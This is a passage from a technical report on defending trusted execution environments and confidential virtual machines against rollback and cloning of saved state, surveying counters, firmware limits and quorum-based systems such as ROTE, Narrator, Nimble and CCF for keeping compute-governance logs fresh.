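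When it batched requests and did not wait for each write to reach the disk, the protected database ran at 72 to 98 percent of the speed of the same SGX database without the protocol. The more serious limitation is that the protocol assumes all clients follow it and trust one another, which Briongos and colleagues note restricts where such a scheme can work. Cachin and colleagues also proved that, under fork-linearizability, a client must sometimes wait for another client to finish, even when the server is honest.

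### How many SGX programs are open to cloning

Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications for defenses against these attacks. The applications came from two public lists, one of research papers and one mainly of open-source projects. For each application, they read the paper that introduced it, and the source code where it was available, to check whether the program seals its state and whether it has any protection against old state or clones. They published the overall counts in 2023 and a more detailed account in 2026.

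The researchers found 14 applications open to cloning, or about one in five of those surveyed. Eleven of the 14 had no protection against forking. The other three, NeXUS, ShieldStore and BI-SGX, used monotonic counters that stopped rollback but not cloning. The survey's table marks only six applications as open to rollback, four of which are also open to cloning. This supports the researchers' view that developers have given cloning less attention than rollback.

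The vulnerable applications fall into three classes:

| Class | Applications | What cloning does |
|---|---|---|
| Databases kept in working memory | 5 | Gives clients different versions of the same data |
| Programs that seal state for use after a restart | 7 | Produces several valid states, any of which the operator may be able to supply later |
| Privacy proxies | 2 | Separates clients whose requests the enclave should mix together |

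The in-memory databases are immune to rollback because they do not seal the information needed to resume after a restart. But two instances running at the same time can still end up with different data. If two clients who share customer records connect to different instances, an update by one client never reaches the other. Aria, one of these databases, keeps a counter for every entry in the instance's own memory, so the counters can be used to detect stale entries within that instance but not to learn anything about another instance.

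Cloning is more powerful against programs that seal their state, because the instances can start with shared data and then diverge. An instance that still holds an older value in memory can keep returning it, even when a counter would prevent a restarted enclave from loading that value. A client that reconnects may assume the enclave has crashed and recovered, when it has in fact reached a different instance. Briongos and colleagues write that cloning can therefore have the same effect as rollback, even in a program that blocks ordinary rollback.

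A fix proposed for BI-SGX, a system for computing on private biological data, is still vulnerable to cloning. Earlier researchers had found that a malicious operating system could answer a request for one data item with a different item. They proposed using a monotonic counter to give each item a unique index and sealing the index with the data. Briongos and colleagues showed that an operator who controls when two instances of the enclave run can make both read the same counter value. Two different items then have the same index, and the enclave accepts either one as correct.

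The privacy proxies are X-Search, which hides who made a web search, and PrivaTube, which does the same for video requests. Both rely on mixing the requests of many users. If each user connects to a separate clone, their requests are not mixed with anyone else's, so the proxy no longer hides who made them. This harms privacy even if every stored record is correct.

The one-in-five figure applies only to the applications Briongos and colleagues examined, not to all SGX software. They excluded libraries and frameworks because cloning needs a concrete enclave to attack. They also excluded projects without documentation; in the categories they considered, 55 of 148 projects lacked proper design documents. They did not count attacks that only made a service unavailable. More than half of the applications they included had no complete open-source implementation, so for many of them the researchers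 had to rely at least partly on a written description.

A rating of "not vulnerable" should also be treated with some caution. The survey lists Phala, a blockchain platform that uses enclaves, as protected because it relies on a shared ledger. Yet Wilde and colleagues, who include three of the survey's four authors, found a cloning attack on it. The table marks none of its seven machine-learning applications as vulnerable to either attack, and two of them use counters against rollback. That is mildly encouraging, but seven research projects are weak evidence about software for recording training runs, which nobody has written yet.

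### Reverting the disk of a confidential virtual machine

The survey covers only SGX. A large training run would use confidential virtual machines, so the survey's percentages don't apply, but the underlying weakness does. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman describe this weakness in general terms in *TEE Is Not a Healer*. A TEE protects a program only while it runs, and once the power is off, someone can replace the program's stored state with an older version without detection.

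An SGX developer decides which data to seal and writes code to do it, but a confidential virtual machine can run unmodified software that writes to a disk as usual. The operator of such a machine therefore reverts the disk. Chu and colleagues, who studied machines on AMD's SEV-SNP and also discuss Intel's TDX, define rollback as making the disk reflect only the earlier part of what the machine wrote. Any program that depends on stored data is exposed, even if it uses a database and never handles the disk directly.

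Common disk protections do not prevent rollback. Linux can encrypt a disk and store an authentication tag for every block, but the tags are on the same disk. *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (Giantsidi, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) explains that an operator can replace the whole disk with an earlier snapshot, and the integrity check passes because the old data and old tags match.

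Chu and colleagues distinguish online rollback, which happens during execution, from offline rollback, which happens while the machine is down. The machine is better protected against online rollback because, while running, it can keep the information for checking its disk in protected memory and reject old blocks. A crash clears that memory, so after an offline rollback the recovering program can't distinguish the attack from a harmless crash and continues from the old data.

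The operator may not have to revert everything. Many file systems and databases first write changes to a recovery log, which they replay after a crash. Giantsidi and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove, repeat or reorder entries in this log, and that recovery would still succeed as long as the result looked consistent. The machine would then resume from a state it had never been in. A hash chain would reveal a missing entry in the middle or a change of order, but not the removal of the latest entries.

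Virtual machines can have clones as well. Chu and colleagues describe a "split-brain" attack, in which the operator pretends that a machine has crashed and waits for its user to follow the normal recovery procedure and start a replacement. Both machines then run at once, and the operator can direct outside traffic to either one.

Storage keys may work differently from SGX sealing. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which an outside party checks a virtual machine's attestation and then sends it the key to its data. Because the outside party takes part in each recovery, it has an opportunity to check more than the code. But the attestation alone does not show how old the disk is. According to the paper, confidential virtual machines have no hardware feature of their own for establishing freshness, so a trusted party elsewhere has to track the latest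 state. The paper lists audit logs and model weights among the data at risk. Reverting a log could let someone deny an action it had recorded, and reverting a model could bring back a backdoor its developer had removed.

Companies that run sensitive services on TEEs already guard against rollback. Chu and colleagues point to Signal's system for recovering users' keys and Microsoft's CCF, a ledger that runs in TEEs, each of which has its own protection. Chu and colleagues' system, Rollbaccine, aims to protect unmodified programs by copying disk writes to other machines.

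Even complete protection against rollback cannot save data that never reached the disk. In the password example, the program forces each new count onto the disk before it checks the password. Chu and colleagues note that without this step, an attacker could crash the machine before the count was saved and get another guess. The saved count would then omit that attempt, even though the disk still held the latest state written to it and no rollback had occurred.

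Without freshness, a valid signature on a compute record shows that the enclave produced the record at some point, but not that the record is the latest or the only one.

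## Counters and secure memory within a single machine

A monotonic counter lets an enclave detect when the host operator has supplied an old copy of its saved state. The counter is kept in non-volatile memory, and software can raise it but never lower it, so the operator should not be able to reset it. Suppose the counter stands at 7 when an enclave has a new log entry to save. The enclave raises the counter to 8, adds the entry and the number 8 to its state, and saves the sealed state on the operator's disk. After a restart, it unseals the file and compares the number inside with the counter. If the operator supplies the older file marked 7, the enclave rejects it, even though its authentication tag is valid.

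One counter can protect any amount of data. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) builds a Merkle tree over all the files of an SGX program and ties each new root to a counter value. If the operator restores an old file, the files no longer match the current root. Restoring the old root as well also fails, because that root is tied to an earlier counter value.

### When the power fails between the two writes

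Each update writes to both the counter and the disk, and the power can fail between the two writes. If the counter has reached 8 but the file marked 8 never reached the disk, the newest file is marked 7. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) points out that the enclave will then reject every file the operator can offer, even if the operator is honest, so its log is permanently lost.

The enclave can't simply accept the file marked 7 after a crash, because the operator can cause a crash, return the enclave to the earlier state and give it a different input. This is an ordinary rollback attack. Memoir prevents it by letting the enclave repeat the interrupted step only with the same input.

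To do this, the protected memory holds the head of a hash chain over all inputs instead of a count. The head after input iₙ is hₙ, and each saved state carries the head for the inputs it reflects. Before passing a new input to the enclave, the host saves that input and the latest state to disk. The enclave then updates the protected hash and processes the input. If the machine crashes before the new state reaches the disk, the host supplies the old state, marked hₙ₋₁, together with iₙ. The enclave hashes hₙ₋₁ with iₙ, confirms that the result matches the protected value, and runs the step again. A different input would give a different hash, so the enclave would reject it.

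Repeating a step is harmless only if the step gives the same result each time. Memoir therefore requires deterministic programs, which take random numbers from a generator with a saved seed and receive the time as an input. A metering program would have to treat its readings as inputs too, because it can't take the same reading twice.

Parno and colleagues also considered letting the program compute a result first and then commit to it. They rejected this because the operator could observe how long the computation took, or how large the result was, before deciding whether to let the program commit. In Memoir, the enclave commits to the input before computing the result.

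Strackx and Piessens (2016) designed *Ariadne* to provide the same two guarantees, that a program's state is never rolled back and never lost, with as little wear on the protected memory as possible. Ariadne saves the new state, marked with the next counter value, before advancing the counter, so the program can continue after a power cut between the two writes. To be safe, the program must also prevent the operator from substituting a different input after the crash.

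Ariadne needs to change only one bit of protected memory per update, which is the theoretical minimum. The operator can restore everything outside the protected memory, so if an update changed no protected bit, the operator could recreate the exact state before the update and no program could detect the difference. An ordinary binary counter often changes more than one bit. Going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000), for instance, changes four. A Gray code orders the values so that neighbours always differ in a single bit, as in the two-bit sequence 00, 01, 11, 10.

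Another solution uses extra counters. Trusted Firmware, a project that develops open-source firmware for Arm chips, has published a design proposal with three. The firmware increments the first counter, writes its new table of stored objects to flash, and then increments the other two. If the last two counters match but lag behind the first, the power may have failed before the new table was complete, so the firmware accepts the old one. Once the second counter has been incremented, the firmware rejects the old table. Between the end of the write and that increment, it would accept either table. The design allows this small window so that the firmware can recover from an interrupted write.

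CRISP gives up automatic recovery when the program crashes after writing its file but before the counter increments. The program then won't start again until someone restores the correct state or removes it. Removing a compute log's state would leave the log empty, so an outside verifier would need to know that this had happened.

### Speed and wear

Hardware counters are slow, and the memory behind them wears out. *ROTE* reports that SGX counters failed after 1.05 million writes. An enclave that updated its counter every 250 milliseconds would reach that limit in a few days, and one that updated it every minute would reach it in two years. Brandenburger and colleagues measured 60 milliseconds per increment on Windows, and *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports 13 increments per second. TPMs have similar limits. Parno and colleagues noted that the TPM specification required chips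 to support only one increment every five seconds, and that a program writing to the chip's general-purpose memory once a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours.

Hartono and colleagues compared published figures for SGX and TPM counters with those for a replay-protected memory block (RPMB), a feature of some flash storage chips that includes a counter.

| Counter | Time to increment | Time to read | Usage limit |
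|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | 1.05 million |
| TPM | About 25 ms | About 15 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million |
| RPMB | About 20 ms | 3.8 ms | 4.3 billion |

These limits are a serious problem for a busy database, but less so for a compute record. A log saved once a minute needs about 526,000 increments a year, and RPMB could sustain that rate for thousands of years.

Programs that save more often can use one counter increment for several saves. CRISP confirms each save immediately and raises the counter later for the whole batch. Until then, the operator can revert the batch. The program can ask to wait until the counter covers its latest save, which would be sensible before signing a compute record for a verifier. In Sommer and colleagues' CVM-Store, a crash can lose one batch in the stricter mode and up to two in the faster mode.

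An optimised version of Memoir writes to the TPM's memory only twice per boot. Parno and colleagues estimated that the memory would last more than 136 years at that rate. This version can recover from an operating system crash but not from an unexpected power failure, so it needs an uninterruptible power supply, which the operator would control in compute governance.

### What became of SGX's counters

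SGX enclaves used to get their counters from the Platform Services Enclave, part of Intel's software that also provided trusted time. ROTE found that reinstalling this software or removing the battery that preserves the machine's firmware settings deleted all the counters. It also noted that the counters were stored outside the processor, in the same flash memory as the firmware.

In a support article last reviewed in August 2021, Intel says that enclaves on server hardware have no Platform Services Enclave. Intel also removed support for it on all Linux systems, including desktops, from version 2.9 of its Linux development kit, but the counters remained available on Windows 10. Briongos and colleagues note that Intel has deprecated SGX on its latest desktop processors and kept it on servers, so Intel is phasing out SGX on the machines with documented counter support.

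Another support article, Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, mentions that some cloud providers use a TPM instead. In the setup it describes, the enclave reaches the TPM through an ordinary program outside the enclave. The operator controls that program, so the enclave has to verify that each response is fresh and comes from the right TPM. In a cloud, the TPM may be virtual and vulnerable to rollback.

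Confidential virtual machines also lack hardware counters. Sommer and colleagues suggest that they use a remote service or an SGX enclave on the same machine instead. But an SGX enclave on a server has no hardware counter either, so it would need its own source of freshness after a restart.

Hardware counters also make an enclave harder to move, because each counter belongs to one machine. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025), which introduced TALOS, proposes transferring the counter's value with the rest of the enclave's state. If the destination does not load the value correctly, the process terminates.

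### One counter, several instances

Counters did not protect three of the applications in Briongos and colleagues' survey from cloning, because an instance that is already running can keep answering from older state in its memory. To prevent this, the instance would have to read the counter before every answer, and each read takes 60 to 140 milliseconds on SGX. Several instances may also share one counter. Intel's *Monotonic Counters* describes a counter shared by all instances of an applet, a small trusted program that runs on a separate platform.

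One application in the survey, Proof of Luck, uses counters to block clones. It reserves every counter on the machine when it starts, so a second instance can't get one and fails to start. No other program on the machine can use a counter either.

An enclave can also use a one-time instance key. Each time it starts, it generates a new key pair, keeps the private key only in working memory and includes the public key in its attestation. A client that has accepted one instance can then recognise it, because a clone will have a different key. If the instance restarts, its key is lost, and the client has to decide whether to trust the replacement. The key also doesn't prevent the operator from directing two clients to different instances from the start. The clients would have to compare keys, or some authority would have to approve one key at a time.

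An enclave can also look for clones itself. Briongos and colleagues' CloneBuster uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. The enclave fills part of the cache with its own data and repeatedly measures how long the data takes to read. Instances of the same program use the same part, so they push out each other's data and slow the reads. A classifier then predicts from the pattern of read times whether a clone is present.

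CloneBuster needs no special hardware and adds about 800 lines of trusted code. Even with another program using the cache heavily, it achieved an F1 score of up to 0.99 out of 1, a measure that combines missed clones and false alarms. But an enclave that runs for months would repeat the test many times, so even a low error rate could produce false alarms. If the enclave is designed to stop after an alarm, a false alarm would interrupt an honest operator's work.

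### Enforcement in firmware

Firmware that starts every enclave can count the instances directly. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) describes Keyfort, which takes this approach. On the RISC-V chips that Keyfort supports, trusted firmware called the security monitor creates and manages the enclaves. Under Keyfort, the monitor refuses to start an enclave if the permitted number of instances is already running. The default limit is one, but a program that needs several instances can set a higher limit. The monitor includes the limit in each attestation, so an outside verifier can check it.

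The monitor also provides monotonic counters. Using a counter added 0.88 to 1.63 percent to the time to save or load a 16-byte state, and less than 0.01 percent for a one-megabyte state. Protection against rollback, cloning and old software versions took 160 lines of code in total.

Like the enclaves it manages, the monitor loses its working memory when the machine restarts. Wilde and colleagues write that its counters need rollback-resistant persistent memory, such as RPMB, to stay reliable across restarts. If every increment were written to RPMB, each would take about 20 milliseconds, the write time that Hartono and colleagues report.

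Wilde and colleagues designed Keyfort for cars and small connected devices, and tested it on a board with four 1.5-gigahertz cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. The board could run at most three enclaves at once. The principle could apply to larger machines, but the measurements provide little evidence about a server with eight GPUs. On Intel and AMD servers, the chipmaker would have to add the one-instance limit, since neither the operator nor the regulator controls the trusted firmware. Separate machines could still run one instance each, because the limit would apply only within a single machine.

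### Firmware versions and application state

Many chips have rollback protection, but it usually applies to firmware. Nvidia says that, at start-up, its automotive chips compare the software's version with a number stored in write-once fuses and block software that is too old. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists downgrading Hopper server systems from firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported", but does not describe the enforcement mechanism.

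Ensuring that a log is current depends on firmware protection, because an operator who could reinstall flawed firmware might be able to bypass the check on the log. Firmware protection alone does not make the log current.

Protecting firmware and application state from rollback takes different kinds of memory. Firmware may change only a few times a year, so a small set of fuses can last the lifetime of a chip. According to Trusted Firmware's proposal, a fuse counter uses up a bit for each value, so a 10-bit counter needs 1,024 bits. A log saved every minute would exhaust that counter in about 17 hours. Application state therefore needs rewritable memory, or a way to save less often.

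### Secure memory on a governance chip

A purpose-built governance chip could avoid several of these problems. Its designers could put rewritable memory next to the processor that writes the log, with no operator-controlled software between them. Petrie and Aarne require such memory for FlexHEG. It would need to hold only a counter and the latest hash, a few dozen bytes. The chip's firmware could also limit the number of logging instances, as Keyfort does, and report the limit to the verifier.

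Keeping the protected value short matters because space on a processor is scarce. To raise the limit on enclave memory from 256 megabytes to 512 gigabytes per server processor, Intel gave up an encryption engine that kept a Merkle tree on the chip, because the tree did not scale easily.

PSA Certified's *Implementing the 10 Security Goals*, guidance from a chip security certification scheme, describes on-chip flash as often the simplest place to keep a rewritable version record. However, not every chip design can include it. The scheme's Level 2, which covers attacks through firmware, also allows the record to be kept in a protected area of an external flash chip. For Level 3, which adds physical attacks, PSA Certified suggests on-chip flash or on-chip memory that can be written only once.

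In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) studied PCs whose built-in TPM relies on counters in a separate flash chip. With physical access, they returned the TPM to an earlier state on two laptops, one with an AMD processor and one with an Intel processor. This defeated the TPM's limit on password attempts and cut the worst-case time to find a four-digit Windows PIN from 69 days to 40 hours. When the paper appeared in November 2026, no affected company had committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Werling and colleagues argue that external counters reintroduce an exposed connection that built-in TPMs were meant to eliminate. If a governance chip needed external memory, its secure enclosure would have to cover that memory and the connection to it.

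On-chip memory removes the exposed connection but must still resist attack by someone who can open the chip. Parno and colleagues exclude sophisticated hardware attacks from their analysis, and Hartono and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the counter. Those assumptions are harder to justify when the operator keeps the machine in its own building for years. Anyone who could set the protected value back could make it match an old log, and nothing else on the machine would show that a newer log had existed.

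Secure memory can also fail by accident. Werling and colleagues lost the flash chip in one of their laptops to a faulty supply voltage. They could not replace it, because the processor would accept only the original chip's secret key, and the manufacturer's repair process allowed only replacing the whole board. If the secure memory in a governance chip failed, the log might survive on disk, but nobody could use the chip to prove that the log was current. A regulator would need a rule for such cases, because the operator could have caused the fault.

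## Groups of machines that keep state fresh for one another

An enclave can also store its latest counter value or hash on other machines. The host operator can still restore old files on the enclave's disk, but after a restart the enclave checks those files against the stored value. A rollback then requires interfering with several machines at once. This also avoids the wear limits of hardware counters, because the other machines can keep the value in working memory.

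### How ROTE updates and recovers a counter

In 2017, *ROTE* proposed this approach for SGX. Every machine in the group runs a helper program called a rollback enclave, which keeps counters for the applications on its own machine and a table of the latest counters from the other rollback enclaves.

Someone first has to decide which machines form the group. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) points out that ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to do this. The administrator has to make sure that only one group exists. If there were two, an application could connect to either, and each could hold a different latest state for it.

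Suppose an application on machine A wants to save a new state. The *ROTE* update then runs as follows:

1. The application asks A's rollback enclave to increment its counter. The rollback enclave does so, and also increments a counter of its own.
2. It signs the new value of its own counter and sends it to the other rollback enclaves.
3. Each of them stores the value in its table and sends back an echo.
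4. A's rollback enclave checks the echoes and returns them to their senders. Each sender checks its returned echo and replies with a final acknowledgement.
5. A's rollback enclave checks the acknowledgements, seals its own state to disk and tells the application to proceed. The application accepts its new state and seals it.

Niu and colleagues, whose system also uses two rounds of messages, explain that one round would be enough if members never had to recover from a restart. The second round protects against rollback through the recovery procedure.

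When A restarts, its rollback enclave agrees on new session keys with the rest of the group. It unseals the file the operator supplies and reads the counter value inside. It then requests the value each other member holds for A and compares the highest with the one in the file. If the file's value is lower, the rollback enclave rejects the file. The members also send the counters they hold for the rest of the group, so A can refill its table.

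The application then recovers by unsealing its own state and comparing the counter inside with the one held by A's rollback enclave. Before answering, the rollback enclave checks with the group again that its own state is the latest.

### Why any two quorums share an honest member

If every update needed an answer from every member, one unplugged machine would stop the whole group. ROTE therefore waits only for a quorum. Let f be the number of members that an attacker has compromised so thoroughly that they may send false answers, and let u be the number that may not answer at all. The *ROTE* authors give the required group size as

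n = f + 2u + 1

Since u members may be silent, the group can wait for at most n − u answers, which is f + u + 1. Two quorums of this size, drawn from the same n members, must have at least

2(f + u + 1) − (f + 2u + 1) = f + 1

members in common. At most f of these are compromised, so at least one honest member belongs to both quorums.

In the smallest case, with f = 1 and u = 1, the group has four members, A to D, and a quorum is three. An enclave raises its counter from 7 to 8 while D is offline, so A, B and C store 8 and D still holds 7. The enclave later restarts, and this time A is offline. D reports 7 because it missed the update. B, which an attacker has compromised, also reports 7. But C reports 8, and since the enclave uses the highest value, it rejects the file marked 7.

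Three members with quorums of two would not be enough. A and B might store the 8, and B and C might answer after the restart. If B gave a false answer, both would report 7, and the enclave would accept the old file.

The two standard group sizes are special cases of the formula. If members can crash but never send false messages, f is zero and the group needs 2u + 1 members, usually written 2f + 1, where f now counts crashes. Any two majorities of such a group share at least one member, which is enough because every member is honest. Such a system is crash-fault-tolerant. If compromised members may also refuse to answer, u must be at least f, so the group needs at least 3f + 1 members. A system of this size can be Byzantine-fault-tolerant, meaning that it works even if f members behave arbitrarily. Surviving two failures takes five members in the first case and seven in the second.

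TEEs make the smaller group attractive. As long as the hardware works, an enclave runs only code that others have attested, so it can't send the false messages that would require a larger group. *Proteus* (Mishra, Gonçalves et al., 2026) reports that industry and academia increasingly run crash-tolerant protocols inside TEEs for this reason.

### Members that forget

But a member with an intact TEE can still lose its memory. A post on the distributed-computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2023) shows that a group whose TEEs lack protected storage still needs 3f + 1 members if an attacker can return the TEEs to their initial state. This result applies when messages can take an unknown time to arrive and the group must keep working when f members fail.

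The proof needs only three members, A, B and C, with B on the attacker's machine. The attacker delays all messages between A and C. B starts normally and exchanges messages only with A. The two form a majority and agree on the value 1. The attacker then resets B to its initial state, gives it a different input and lets it exchange messages only with C. B and C also form a majority, and they agree on 0. B ran the correct program both times, but A and C now hold conflicting results, just as if B had sent one of them false messages.

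A group can return to 2f + 1 members if each TEE uses a one-time instance key, which a restart erases. The other members then treat a restarted TEE as a non-member until they agree to admit it. Decentralized Thoughts notes that everyone has to agree on the list of current keys, which requires a trusted set-up or an outside authority. The group can admit replacements as long as at least f + 1 members have kept running, but it stops if more than f restart at once.

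Keshavarzi and colleagues work out more exactly how much forgetting costs. In their crash-restart-rollback model, a machine always runs the correct program, but it may stop, restart, or restart with older contents on its disk. They ask how many machines it takes to store a value reliably, so that a read always returns the latest completed write and every request eventually finishes. The answer depends on three limits:

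- k is the number of faulty machines, which either roll back at least once, stop for good or never stop crashing.
- r is the number of these that roll back.
- b is the number of healthy machines that restart at least once but always keep their latest state.

The group needs

n ≥ 2k + min(b, r) + 1

The minimum appears because a group can deal with a restart in two ways. One is to let restarted machines use what is on their disks, and to make every read and write wait for n − k machines. Any two sets of that size share at least r + 1 machines, so at least one shared machine has not rolled back. This takes r more machines than an ordinary crash-tolerant group.

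The other approach is to never let a restarted machine answer reads again, although it still accepts writes. Writes wait for n − k machines and reads for k + 1, so the two sets share at least one machine that has never restarted. This approach needs no disk, but it takes b extra machines because up to b healthy machines can no longer answer reads.

With k = 2 and r = 2, the group needs five machines if no healthy machine ever restarts, six if one does, and seven if two or more do. A Byzantine-fault-tolerant group that survives two failures also needs seven. If the members ran on the training machines, restarts would be common and the group would probably need seven. Fewer could be enough on separate machines that rarely restart.

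These limits cover the whole life of the system, and over several years every machine might roll back at some point. Keshavarzi and colleagues therefore also study a version in which any number of machines may roll back, provided it doesn't happen too often. This requires at least d + c + 1 machines, where d is the number that stop for good or never stop crashing, and c is the number that crash at least once. For example, if three machines crash at some point and one of them is permanently lost, the group needs five.

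Keshavarzi and colleagues' algorithm, TEE-Rex, keeps stored values correct however often machines restart, but it may stop making progress if they restart too often. It needs neither hardware counters nor durable storage. Recovery is the difficult part, because it is unsafe for a restarted machine to simply ask a quorum for its data and copy the newest answer. They also found safety bugs in some earlier storage systems that let machines recover.

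### Narrator and the problem of a second group

Niu and colleagues found a similar weakness in ROTE, whose restart procedure let an attacker create two groups running in parallel and so roll back or fork the applications that depended on them. In their system, Narrator, a member accepts a restarted machine only after at least f other members have answered a message, which confirms that the member still belongs to a working majority.

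Narrator has 2f + 1 members, each on a different SGX machine, and assumes that all their TEEs are intact. The members store a hash of each application's state and latest input instead of a counter, because a counter value can match two different saved states if the enclave crashes at the wrong moment. As in Memoir, the enclave records each input before processing it.

Narrator uses a blockchain in place of ROTE's trusted administrator. When a member first starts, it derives an identifier from its sealing key, so every copy of the program on that machine gets the same one. The member posts the identifier on the blockchain, together with a hash of the group's public keys, and begins work only when it has proof that the blockchain accepted the entry. A second copy on the same machine would find the identifier already taken and stop.

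The operator controls the network, so it could show the second copy an old version of the blockchain in which the identifier is still free. This would not help, because the second copy must also post its own entry, and the blockchain would reject it. This strictness also affects honest operators, because a member that crashes after posting its entry but before receiving the proof can never join. Niu and colleagues accept this because set-up happens only once. Once the group is running, its members no longer use the blockchain. The researchers did not build this part of the system or measure its speed.

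Narrator stops working if more than f members are down at once. A restarting member needs answers from f + 1 working members, so if a power cut restarts most of the group, none of them can rejoin. The application's files may still be on disk, but nobody can confirm that they are the latest. Niu and colleagues do not count this as a successful attack, because users would notice it and no application would resume from old state. For a compute record, a fault in one building could end the log.

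### Nimble and replacing members safely

*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, describes a ledger service for cloud customers that deals with this risk by replacing members before too many have failed. An ordinary cloud storage service holds the full ledger as a hash chain, and a group of small programs called endorsers holds only the latest entry of each ledger. The endorsers run in TEEs, keep this entry in working memory, and have no command for going back to an earlier one.

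To read the latest entry, a customer's enclave sends a nonce. Each endorser signs the nonce together with the entry it holds, and the enclave accepts the answer only if a majority of endorsers have signed the same nonce and entry. With five endorsers, any two majorities of three share at least one endorser, which is enough because Angel and colleagues assume that every TEE works as intended.

Customers can also keep their data elsewhere and put only a hash in Nimble. The enclave first saves its new state, marked with the next ledger position, and then adds the hash to the ledger. If it crashes between these steps, it finds on restart that the saved state is one position ahead of the ledger and adds the missing hash. Each hash has a fixed position, so repeating the request can't add it twice.

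A planned replacement has three steps:

1. Each old endorser signs its final state and the list of new endorsers, and then erases its signing key.
2. The new endorsers load the ledgers' latest entries.
3. They begin work only after checking signed final states from a majority of the old group.

Once an old endorser erases its key, it can't sign anything more, so two groups can't both continue the same ledger. Angel and colleagues used a program verifier to prove the safety of Nimble's core protocol. They also kept the trusted code small so that customers could read it themselves. The rest of the system, which an honest provider needs to keep the service running, can fail without causing an enclave to accept old state.

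If a majority of endorsers fail before anyone replaces them, their memory is lost. Angel and colleagues write that Nimble must then either stop or give up its guarantee.

### CCF and a second confirmation

*Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes CCF, a Microsoft system that both runs an application and stores its ledger. CCF is meant for parties that don't trust one another, who govern the system through a programmable contract and can audit how the contract is applied. Microsoft uses it in commercial services, including Azure Confidential Ledger. A regulator and several AI developers would be roughly this kind of consortium, although CCF's designers did not build it for compute records.

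According to Mishra and colleagues, systems such as CCF fully trust their TEEs. These systems run a crash-tolerant protocol, in which a majority of members confirm each entry. Mishra and colleagues warn that a single compromised TEE could be enough to roll back the entire log. Users might not notice unless they checked for it.

Proteus, proposed by Mishra and colleagues, adds a second, slower confirmation. A majority first commits an entry, as in existing systems. Later messages also serve as votes in a Byzantine-fault-tolerant protocol that audits the entry, so the audit needs no additional messages. An attacker who breaks the TEEs in one part of the group can undo only those committed entries that have not yet been audited. The audit can fall behind by only a fixed amount. Users can accept most entries when they are committed and wait for the audit only when an entry is sensitive or someone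 has just discovered a flaw in the hardware.

Proteus ran about as fast as CCF. A regulator that checks compute records days or months later would have no reason to skip the audit.

### Storing less with the clients or more on other machines

The members of a group can also be clients. In Lightweight Collective Memory, a protocol by Brandenburger and colleagues, each client keeps a short record of its own last operation. This requires no hardware counter or second server, and the enclave can move to another machine without losing protection. The protocol can detect a rollback, but it can't recover the missing state.

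All clients share one communication key, which an administrator generates and gives to them and to the enclave, so the protocol fails if the administrator or any client colludes with the host operator. When a client leaves, the administrator has to give everyone else a new key. Clients also have to stay in contact, if necessary by sending dummy requests at regular intervals. A regulator acting as a client would need to send requests often, since it can't detect the loss of entries made after its last request unless other clients have seen them.

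Rollbaccine, by Chu and colleagues, instead copies every disk write to backup machines. It sits between a confidential virtual machine's file system and its disk. After a rollback, it restores the missing data from a backup so the machine can continue. Nimble would only detect that the data was old, and an application has to call it explicitly.

Rollbaccine waits for the backups only on writes that must survive a crash, which programs already mark. It copies the rest in the background, because waiting for every write would be slow and a disk is allowed to lose unmarked writes in a crash. A logging program would have to mark each entry correctly, or a crash could still remove the latest ones.

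Recovery works only if at least one machine still has the data. Chu and colleagues also assume that TEEs are as secure as their makers say, and they exclude physical attacks.

### What the protection costs

The researchers measured these systems on different hardware and with different tasks, so the results are only roughly comparable.

| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | Group on a local network | 1–2 milliseconds added per update |
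| Narrator | Five members on a simulated local network | About 6,000 updates per second, 3–8 milliseconds each |
| Nimble, with its ledger in memory | Cloud service | 50,000 requests per second, under 3 milliseconds each |
| Nimble, with its ledger in Azure Table storage | Cloud service | About 3,000 writes per second, 30 milliseconds each |
| Lightweight Collective Memory | Database in SGX | 72–98 percent of the unprotected database's speed |
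| Rollbaccine | Two applications and a simulated web server | At most 19 percent overhead |
| Rollbaccine | Simulated mail server that often forces writes to disk | 71 percent throughput overhead and 2.7 times the latency |

Niu and colleagues report that Narrator handles about 30 times as many updates as ROTE, but their detailed figures, 5,880 per second for Narrator and 231 for ROTE, give a ratio closer to 25. Nearly all of the gain comes from batching, which processes up to 60 requests together. Without it, Narrator handled 231 updates per second, the same as ROTE, and they acknowledge that ROTE could use batching too.

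Any of these speeds would probably be fast enough for compute records. If each of the 12,500 virtual machines in a run on 100,000 chips saved its log once a minute, the group would receive about 208 updates per second, well within the capacity of even the slower version of Nimble.

Distance between members adds delay. In a simulated network with a 20-millisecond round trip, a Narrator update took 44 to 51 milliseconds. ROTE updates took hundreds of milliseconds when the members were in different parts of the world. Niu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping all members in one data centre. For compute records, it would be better to spread the members across data centres, because members in one building are likely to have the same operator, and a log that saves once a minute can easily wait half a second.

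### Who has to own the members

Narrator and Nimble both allow a single cloud provider to run every member, even though their threat models include the provider as a possible attacker. This is consistent because both systems depend on the assumption that nobody can read or change an enclave while it runs. Under that assumption, a provider that owns the whole group can shut it down but can't make it confirm old state.

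Even so, each design depends on something outside the provider's control. Nimble's customers must know a public identifier, a hash of the first endorsers' keys, which distinguishes the original group from any later one. Narrator depends on its blockchain, ROTE on its administrator, and Lightweight Collective Memory on clients who keep their own records. The ROTE paper also acknowledges that an attacker can defeat the protection by resetting every machine in the group to its initial state.

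The assumption about intact TEEs is much harder to defend in compute governance. Angel and colleagues exclude physical attacks because cloud customers already accept that risk when they rent a TEE, but a regulator has no such reason to accept it.

Quorum arithmetic also assumes that only a limited number of members fail, and machines with one owner may all fail together. Mishra and colleagues address this by sorting members into platforms, which are groups of machines that an attacker might compromise as a unit because they have the same hardware, operator or location. Their condition for the total number of machines is

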